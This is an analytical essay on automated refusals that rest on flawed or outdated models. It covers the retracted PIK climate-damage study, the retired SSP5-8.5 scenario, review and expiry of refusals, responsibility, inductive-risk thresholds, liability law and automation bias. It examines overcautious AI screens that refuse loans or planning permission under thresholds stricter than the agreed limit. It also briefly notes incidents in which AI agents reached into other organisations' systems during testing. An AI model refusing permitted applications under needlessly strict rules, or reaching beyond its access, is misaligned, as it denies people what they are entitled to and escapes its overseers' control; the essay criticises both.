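The error was in the data for one small economy. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted with the wrong kind of exchange rate, while the later figures came from a different source, so the economy appeared to jump where the two series met. The model estimated how weather affects growth, and a false jump in one country could distort that estimate for everywhere else. The earth science magazine Eos reported that leaving Uzbekistan out cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to about 23%.

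Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, raised a second problem. The study used data from regions within countries, and its model treated those regions as more independent than they were. If a drought and a recession hit ten neighbouring regions together, the regions provide much less evidence than ten separate cases, just as ten flood models with shared errors can count as two. The study's original ranges were therefore too narrow.

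The three researchers corrected the Uzbek data, added controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new costs, and Euronews (2025) reported the change in the probability that climate damage would cost more than acting to limit it.

| Result for mid-century | Original | Revised |
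|---|---|---|
| Income loss, middle estimate | 19% | 17% |
| Income loss, likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |
| Damage per year | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to two degrees | 6 times | 5 times |
| Chance that damage costs more than action | 99% | 91% |

*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The three researchers agreed to the retraction and plan to submit a new version. The retraction notice described the changes as "too substantial for a correction". Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The researchers replied that the correlations faded with distance.

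EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports separate estimates, from data without the Uzbek error, that have the same sign and order of magnitude as the retracted ones. This supports the general direction of the retracted estimates, so the retraction doesn't show that climate change would cost little. But an automated rule usually needs more precision than an order of magnitude.

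A bank's AI might refuse thirty-year loans to coal plants on the strength of this study. If it refuses whenever the central estimate of lost income exceeds 15%, the refusals stand after the revision. If it refuses only when even the low end of the likely range exceeds 10%, every refusal loses its basis, because the low end fell from 11% to 6%. Under that second rule, an applicant could accurately say that the reason for the refusal had disappeared, even though PIK could accurately say that the central estimates had barely changed. The bank would have to rerun its own rule on the revised figures to know whether a refusal still stands.

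The central banks' network handled part of this well. It posted a warning on its website in August 2025, when the critiques appeared. On the day of the retraction, it told users to keep the retraction in mind and listed which results depended on the paper (NGFS, 2025). Its short-term scenarios did not depend on the paper, and neither did its estimates of damage from extreme events, which dated from the previous edition. The network promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific committee to advise on them.

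That left about a year in which users knew the old damage function was unsound but had no official replacement. The network reminded them that its scenarios are not forecasts and that it accepts no liability for how people use them. An automated screen needs a rule for such a gap. It could return to the version before the unsound one, which gave losses a third as large, or it could stop refusing automatically and send the affected cases to a person. The second option seems safer, because a fault in the later version doesn't make the earlier one sound.

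### A scenario overtaken, or wrong from the start?

Climate modellers retired SSP5-8.5 without having to correct a calculation error. It was the highest emissions scenario in the previous round of modelling and the successor to the RCP8.5 pathway in England's flood maps. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and called SSP5-8.5's emissions "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policies and the recent trend in emissions. They describe plausibility as a subjective judgement and decline to give any of their scenarios a probability.

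The new upper scenario, High, has the highest emissions the team considers plausible if governments roll back their current policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. High produces 3.3 degrees of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4, compared with 4.7 degrees for SSP5-8.5. The world emits about 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 under High and about 126 billion under SSP5-8.5.

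People disagree about whether this means the old scenario, RCP8.5, was a mistake. President Trump, whose executive order had already criticised RCP8.5, posted that the projections had been "WRONG!". Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longstanding critic of the scenario, had argued a year earlier that real emissions were already so far below RCP8.5 that events had "falsified" it. In *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, he adds that researchers never tested systematically whether it was a plausible worst case, but simply used the most extreme scenario available.

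Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, accept part of this. The scenario's designers took it from around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then, and many people later misdescribed it as business as usual. But when RCP8.5 was released in 2011, emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive, and a doubling of emissions over the century seemed possible. They estimate that policy and technology account for about 0.7 degrees of the 1.7-degree gap between RCP8.5 and the new scenario based on current policies. The remaining gap of roughly 1 degree doesn't reflect progress, because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5.

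Their estimate has the same problem as the lockdown figure, because it depends on a guess at what emissions would have been without the policies, which they call "inherently unknowable". Alarm about high-emissions projections may have encouraged some of those policies and so helped make the scenario implausible. Pielke is right that the scenario should not have been used as a forecast, but that doesn't show that planners were wrong to test a sea wall against it in 2011, when there was much less evidence against it.

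If events overtook the scenario, the refusal may have been reasonable when the council made it, and the refused developer can ask only for a fresh decision. If the council treated a known worst case as the expected future, the decision was faulty from the start. It is hard to argue that events overtook the scenario behind a 2026 refusal, because researchers had been questioning its plausibility since at least 2017. But the council could answer that it was deliberately testing the houses against an unlikely future, as ministers' guidance required.

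Retiring the old scenario doesn't automatically clear the site for building. Suppose the new scenarios lower the projected test flood in 2070 from 5.2 metres to 5.1. The houses, with floors at 5.0 metres, would still fail, though a neighbour's scheme with floors at 5.15 metres would now pass. The houses also have to last until 2126, and in the High scenario warming continues after 2100, coming close by 2150 to the temperatures that the old scenario reached half a century earlier. The council can't recalculate the flood level yet, because modelling groups only began running the new scenarios in 2026.

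### Preparing for a later check

The council can do most of the work of a later review on the day it refuses. It should write down some things that the same models project for the next few years, so that somebody can score them. Suppose the flood model implies that surges will cover a footpath beside the estuary in one year out of five. If the path stays dry for twenty years, the model is in trouble, because the chance of that would be

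$$0.8^{20}\approx1\%$$

If the path floods in nine or more of the twenty years, the evidence against the model is about as strong, but it suggests that the model underestimates flooding and that the council may have approved houses it should have refused. Checking many footpaths around the coast would give an answer sooner, though not as quickly as the number of paths suggests, since one storm can flood dozens of them.

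The score has to separate errors in the model from errors in its emissions scenario, as the checks on old climate projections did, so the reviewer should put the real emissions into the model before judging it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that predicts ordinary storm surges correctly in 2035 could still be missing an ice-sheet process that hasn't started to matter.

The direct remedy for selective labels, which near-term scores don't solve, is to allow a few borderline cases, chosen by lot, and watch what happens. Suppose the screen would refuse 200 garden offices because it puts their chance of flooding at 10% a year. The council lets 20 of them go ahead, with a warning to the owners. Over five years, those 20 should have about ten floods between them if the screen's figure is right, and about one if the true figure is 1%. Choosing by lot stops officers from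 picking the sites that look safest, so each office in the sample represents ten of those the screen would have refused.

This works only for harms that are frequent and fairly small. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the expected number of floods across the same 20 offices in five years would be half a flood, too few to show whether the projection was right. A bank could reasonably test its fraud filter by letting through some small suspicious payments and covering any losses. A council should not let forty families move onto a flood plain to test a projection. It would do better to monitor the empty field and any older houses next to it that were built before the screen existed.

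If the block changes the hazard itself, reviewers have to compare places that acted differently. Germany's emergency brake applied to districts that had gone above 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people, so researchers could compare districts just above the limit with those just below it. The comparison would be imperfect, because people carry infections across district boundaries, but it would rely less on a model's assumptions than the English estimate does.

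None of this helps if nobody can tell which refusals relied on which model. The network of central banks could say within hours which of its results depended on the retracted paper because it knew how it had built them. A council would need to keep the records behind its refusals in a register searchable by model, along with working copies of the models. Suppliers often replace AI models, so a council that had used one through an online service might be unable to rerun the calculation a few years later.

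Refusals should also expire. Germany's pandemic law ended on a fixed date, which forced parliament to decide again if it wanted the restrictions to continue. An expiry date matters less in planning, because a refused developer can usually reapply. But reapplying costs money and depends on the developer noticing that the science has changed, whereas an expiry date requires the council to review the refusal without being asked. The right interval depends on when useful information is likely to arrive. An epidemic restriction could expire after a few weeks, and a refusal based on sea level might expire when the next national projections are published. The council would also have to run the current model at each review, or renewal would become a formality.

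Some events should prompt a review before the expiry date. When a model's producer withdraws it, or a journal retracts the study behind it, the council should have a duty to find the refusals that depended on it and tell the people concerned. It could then sort the refusals by how far each scheme missed the limit. For example, if the correction could lower projected flood levels by at most 20 centimetres, the council could let the refusal stand for any scheme that failed by more than that. It would reopen the rest, and an officer would decide urgent cases if there was no replacement model yet.

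The same search should cover approvals. When the central banks' network tripled the losses it projected in 2024, the change cast doubt on decisions that had let projects go ahead. A council can't easily undo an approval once people live in the houses, but it can warn them, fit flood doors or bring forward work on the sea wall.

### Would anything ever be settled?

The obvious objection to reopening every case after each model update is that nobody could rely on a decision. Climate modellers start a new round every six or seven years, and suppliers update their software far more often. A landowner who has been refused needs to know whether to sell the field. A neighbour may have bought a house for the view across it, and the council may have planned a school around new houses somewhere else. None of them could plan, and the council's officers would spend their time on old files instead of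 new applications.

Repeated reopening also favours building. Suppose each new version of a model has a 10% chance of turning a borderline refusal into an approval, simply because the results move around a little. After ten versions, the chance that at least one of them approves the scheme is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$$

The developer needs only one favorable projection, because nobody will demolish the houses when a later version of the model produces an unfavorable one. A rule meant to correct mistakes would gradually let through most borderline cases, including those the council had been right to refuse.

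This is a good reason to limit reopening but not to forbid it. An ordinary update needn't reopen any refusal before its expiry date. A withdrawal or a proven error should reopen only those refusals whose margin was small enough for the error to matter. To stop developers from gaining approval by luck, the council could require a reopened scheme to pass by more than the usual difference between one model version and the next. These limits would leave most decisions in place, and the landowner and the neighbour could see from a published timetable when a refusal might change.

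Some uncertainty would remain, partly for people who had done nothing wrong, such as the neighbour with the view. But the alternative is to hold the developer to a refusal that the council could no longer justify. Courts and planners value finality because it lets people get on with their lives, and a landowner whose field stays empty because of a conversion error in a spreadsheet gets little of that benefit.

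## Who answers for a block that was wrong?

A landowner whose field stays empty because of a wrong refusal will want someone to answer for it. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign if a clerk typed in the wrong floor height, but much harder if every figure was right and the rule was too strict.

Suppose a family applies to build one house beside the estuary. The screen calculates a 0.3% chance of flooding each year, which is correct, and refuses because its threshold is 0.1%. The house is worth £2,000 a year to the family, and a flood would cost £400,000, counting the danger to the people inside. On expected value, the threshold should be

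$$\frac{2{,}000}{400{,}000}=0.5\%$$

which is also the national limit. At 0.3%, the expected flood loss is £1,200 a year, so the refusal wastes £800 a year. The 0.1% figure was the software's default setting. The supplier's manual explained how many more schemes this setting would refuse than the national limit would, and the council switched the screen on without changing it.

| Candidate | What they knew | What they controlled |
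|---|---|---|
| Flood modellers | How accurate the 0.3% was, but not how a council would use it | The flood model |
| Officials who chose the scenario | How cautious their choice was | The sea level fed into the model |
| Ministers | Why they had set the national limit at 0.5% | The national guidance, but not the screen's settings |
| The screen's developer | How many more schemes a lower threshold refuses | The default setting and the manual |
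| The council | The national limit, and the manual if anyone read it | Whether to use the screen, and at what setting |
| The planning officer | The recommendation and a one-line reason | This file, for a few minutes |

### Many hands and a convenient machine

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems to have caused the harm. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting firms own software without being liable for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

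Six candidates contributed to the family's refusal, but only the developer and the council contributed to the 0.1% figure. The problem of many hands is therefore smaller here than it looks, provided someone recorded who chose each number.

Blaming the computer is harder to prevent. After the government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm". An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) objected that the algorithm had done what people told it to do, and that those people had kept their positions. The second complaint goes too far, because within two weeks of the results Ofqual's chief regulator had resigned and the education department's top civil servant had lost his job. But the education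 secretary, who had told Ofqual to keep grades close to those of earlier years, stayed in office for another year.

Matthias made a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because neither of them can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting. Nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly, and Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*. He thinks society has to either accept such gaps or give up learning machines, and that giving them up isn't realistic.

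The family's case has no such gap, because nothing the screen learned affected the 0.1% threshold. There might be one if the AI had chosen the threshold itself, but even then somebody would have decided to let it choose.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias argues that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms if everybody knew the program's limits. But known limits seem to support the opposite conclusion, because the people who adopted the program could estimate how many healthy patients would get a false diagnosis, even if nobody could predict which ones. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular machine won't make an error, so it doesn't help in assigning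 responsibility. But responsibility doesn't require that kind of guarantee. A railway that knowingly runs trains whose brakes fail once in ten thousand stops is responsible for the crashes, even though it couldn't predict at which stops the brakes would fail.

On this view, whoever adopts a decision rule answers for its foreseeable errors. The council adopted the 0.1% threshold, and the manual described the threshold's effects, so the council answers to the family. The developer answers to the council for choosing such a strict default, and would bear much more of the blame if it had concealed those effects from the council. The principle doesn't cover errors nobody could have foreseen, such as those caused by an ice-sheet process unknown in 2026, so it narrows Matthias's gap but doesn't close it.

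In practice the officer might get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how the public and the press assign responsibility after accidents with automated systems. Elish argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot handed control to confused pilots. The council officer had the formal power to stop the refusal, but had only a one-line reason to go on and could not change the threshold.

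It helps to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that the code requires AI companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The code covers the systemic risks of general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply to a council's flood screen. A council could still copy the idea by making one person responsible for the threshold and having someone outside that person's team check its effects.

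### The moral choice in a threshold

The choice between 0.1% and 0.5% involves *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner argued that nobody can take this risk without making a value judgement. He pointed out that people should demand much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

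A threshold implies an exact ratio between the two kinds of error. Let $C_a$ be the cost of allowing a house in a year when it floods and $C_b$ the cost of refusing it in a year when it would have stayed dry. Refusing is better when $p\,C_a>(1-p)\,C_b$, so the threshold is

$$p^{*}=\frac{C_b}{C_a+C_b}$$

Setting the threshold at 0.5% means counting a wrong permission as 199 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and setting it at 0.1% means counting it as 999 times as bad. The 0.5% threshold is right for the family's house, where permission brings a net loss of £398,000 in a flood year and refusal loses £2,000 in a dry year. The supplier's default therefore involved a moral judgement, even if an engineer chose it because it was a round number.

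In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to judgements scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as what counts as evidence. In 1980 and 1990, other pathologists re-examined the liver slides from a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and the tumour counts differed. A pathologist who classes borderline slides as cancerous will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. A hydrologist makes a similar choice when deciding whether an odd tide reading is a surge or a broken gauge.

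Jeffrey defended value-free advice, in which scientists only report probabilities, because many people may use the same estimate and a mistake could have very different consequences for each of them. No single standard of proof would suit them all. The flood modellers reported 0.3%, and an insurer, a council and a camping club could each use that figure differently.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on 0.3% also means accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is 0.3%. The modellers could hedge by giving only a range, as Betz recommends, but advisers often can't choose how to express themselves. The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out in 2012 that they may have to fit what they believe into a prescribed format, such as the IPCC's standard likelihood terms, and that rounding up or down then has consequences. A screen that accepts only one number is an extreme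 case of such a format.

Value-free advice is still worth aiming for, because it keeps the largest value judgement in the open, in the threshold. Douglas argues that scientists, like everybody else, have a duty to consider how their mistakes could harm people. This makes them responsible for the judgements they can't avoid, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. The EU court in *Pfizer* reserved that decision for political institutions. The supplier has even less standing than the scientists to set the threshold, because its customers are councils and nobody in the town can vote it out.

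Elected bodies are the best candidates to set the threshold, though they are imperfect. Ministers can't consult the people who will live at the estuary in 2070, and a council's voters may include neighbours who would welcome a refusal to protect their view. If the council wants to be stricter than the national limit, its members should vote on the new threshold in public after being told that 0.1% means 999 to one.

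### Which mistakes get noticed?

A flooded house appears in the news, but a family that never got its house is much less visible, and nobody may ever learn that the refusal was a mistake. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug. Committees had held many hearings on drugs it had approved.

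A simple calculation shows how this could affect a threshold. Suppose an official is blamed for a share $a$ of the floods in houses the council allowed and a share $b$ of the benefits it wrongly refused. An official who cared only about blame would use the threshold

$$\frac{b}{a}\times0.5\%$$

If the official gets the blame for every flood but for only one in five lost benefits, the threshold drops to 0.1%, the same as the supplier's default.

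This can reverse when the harm is decades away. If only a tenth of the floods would happen before the official retires, $a$ is 0.1, and the threshold rises to 1%. An official with this motive would be too cautious about an epidemic next month and too relaxed about coastal flooding in 2070. A supplier that expects to be in business for decades might remain cautious.

Organised applicants can also draw public attention to refusals. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters because they believed its slow approvals were killing people, and the agency soon gave patients with life-threatening illnesses faster access to new drugs. A national housebuilder can put similar pressure on a council, but a family with one plot can't, so small applicants are the most likely to face an overcautious screen for years.

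### On trial for reassurance

The best-known prosecution of expert advisers involved a danger that officials had played down. By early 2009, months of small tremors had alarmed people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met there as advisers to the national government, with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department. In a television interview that day, De Bernardinis called the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, an idea that seismologists reject. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that their families used to go outdoors after a tremor but stayed inside that night because they felt reassured.

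In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge criticised them for analysing the risk superficially and giving people false comfort. Many reports instead described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The president of Italy's national risk commission, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest, arguing that nobody could give calm scientific advice under such pressure.

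In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassuring statements, upheld part of the case against him, and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the result a year later.

The appeal ruling fits the principle that people answer for what they controlled, since the experts had discussed the risk and De Bernardinis had turned that discussion into a message for the public. But De Bernardinis may also have taken blame that belonged to people above him. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, had described the planned meeting in a recorded phone call as a media operation to calm people. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

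The convictions could easily encourage advisers to exaggerate danger, because nobody prosecuted an expert for keeping people outdoors overnight needlessly. But in the days before the earthquake, the Italian authorities had reported Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who predicted earthquakes from radon gas, for spreading panic. At the estuary, De Bernardinis's closest counterpart would be a council leader who told buyers that the screen had proved their houses safe, when it had only shown that the projected risk was below a limit.

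### What the law covers in December 2026

Liability mainly concerns who has to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse liability with responsibility in general. A council might owe the family an explanation and an apology but no money, which is roughly its position at present.

In England an applicant who wins a planning appeal gets permission to build but usually no damages for the lost time. If the council behaved unreasonably, the planning inspector can order it to pay the costs of the appeal. A human rights claim is possible where a restriction puts an excessive burden on one person, as in Nigel Mott's salmon case. The family would struggle to show such a burden over an empty plot.

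The EU's new rules on defective products would matter if the family and its council were in, say, the Netherlands. Member states have to put them into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. But it protects only natural persons, so a housebuilding company couldn't claim at all. It also covers only death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. "Pure economic loss" does not by itself lead to liability. The family has lost £800 a year but none of their property has been damaged, so the directive almost certainly doesn't cover them.

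The directive treats a wrong approval differently. When a product is meant to prevent damage, a court deciding whether it is defective must consider any failure to prevent it. If a screen approved a house that then flooded, the owner might have a claim against the screen's supplier for the ruined floors. A supplier that might have to pay for wrong approvals but never for wrong refusals has a financial reason to set a low threshold for refusal. The incentive is weaker for distant harms. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so a supplier that sold a screen in 2027 wouldn't have to pay for a flood in 2070.

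Other claims remain possible under national law. Someone refused a loan by an automated system that broke EU data protection law can seek compensation for the breach, but a threshold can be too strict without breaking that law. Contracts can also make customers bear losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by fault in developing or using AI, and could have helped with financial losses where national law already allowed such claims. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members argued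 that the AI Act was enough. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the renewed interest was prompted by incidents in which AI agents reached into other organisations' systems during testing. Wrongful refusals have received much less attention.

The pending American proposals have a similar emphasis. None of those below is law, and any that are formal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

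- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It wouldn't help anybody who had been refused something.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a claim, and says that a design could also fail for being "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define. A family might argue that a 0.1% default was such a design, but the supplier could reply that its manual gave fair warning.
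- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This could matter to refused applicants, who have no contract with the company behind the screen. But the draft is about harm that AI agents cause, and a court might not see a refusal in that way.
- A draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It comes closest to the principle that whoever adopts a rule answers for its foreseeable errors, because it would cover the organisation using the AI as well as the one that built it.

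Some scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer has to pay for wrongs committed at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer pays only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. Software currently has no legal duties to breach. Giving it some might solve that problem, but it wouldn't help the family, because a human clerk who faithfully applied the council's 0.1% threshold would probably have committed no legal wrong either.

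### Can an officer catch the mistake?

Organisations often respond to worries about automated refusals by promising that a person can override them. Human reviewers catch some errors, but they also tend to defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group got about 80% of scans right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to below 50% when the suggestion was wrong.

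*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, though nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the callers and could look up family records, so they had other evidence to compare with the score.

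*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. A planning officer can therefore catch things it misses, such as a new garden wall or a misread map. But the officer has no extra information about the sea in 2070, so is likely to defer to the computer on the most uncertain part of the decision.

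Overrides are also a poor way to find a bad threshold. Each file the officer opens shows a correct estimate and a correct application of the rule, so no single file looks wrong. The problem shows up only when somebody counts the refusals and finds, say, 300 schemes in a year with a flood risk between 0.1% and 0.5%. That count should go every month to the person who is responsible for the threshold and can change it.

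Blame discourages overrides too. An officer who overrules a refusal will be personally responsible if the house floods, while one who accepts it can put part of the blame on the screen. The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, but that duty doesn't apply until December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Awareness alone probably won't achieve much. If a council wants to hold officers responsible for overrides, it has to give them the figures behind each recommendation and enough time to review each file, and must not penalise them for rejecting a recommendation in good faith.

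### Paying for reasonable mistakes

Sometimes nobody is to blame. Suppose the threshold for blocking was 0.5%, the best model in 2026 estimated a site's risk at 0.6%, and a better model in 2035 estimates it at 0.2%. The refusal was reasonable, but the family still lost nine years. Matthias compares such cases to a Mars rover that falls into a hole through nobody's fault. Society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

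Governments have compensated people for losses from some precautions but not others. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the government paid farmers more than £1 billion for slaughtered animals, including healthy ones killed to stop the disease from spreading. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim from a hotel and restaurant owner whose business had closed under pandemic rules, and left it to politicians to decide what help to offer. Landowners in England have needed permission to develop their land since 1947, and they too normally get no compensation when it is refused. They can require the council to buy the land if the refusal leaves it with no reasonable use, but land that can still be used for grazing doesn't qualify.

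It would be fairer to pay the refused family something, because they lose out so that other people can be safer. But if councils paid for lost profits, speculators would have a reason to propose houses on the worst flood plains just to be paid when they were refused. Councils that couldn't afford the payments might also approve dangerous schemes. A reasonable compromise would be to repay applicants' fees and survey costs, and to pay more to people who lose something they already had, such as a business that an automated rule has closed.

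Usually nobody can show that a particular house would have stayed dry, so the payment should depend on something easier to establish. A council could pay whenever it reverses a refusal because the model was corrected or withdrawn. If councils screened 100,000 applications a year, refused 5,000 and later reversed 100 of those refusals on these grounds, payments of £10,000 each would total £1 million, or £10 per application screened.

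A flat charge of £10 would spread the cost but wouldn't discourage overcautious thresholds, because a supplier with a strict default would pay the same as one that had set its default carefully. Basing the charge on each supplier's record of reversed refusals would give suppliers a reason to avoid such refusals. But correcting a flood model wouldn't reverse the refusal for the family with the 0.3% risk, because the model's risk estimate was right. The family would be compensated only if the scheme also paid when a council admitted that the threshold it had chosen was too strict.
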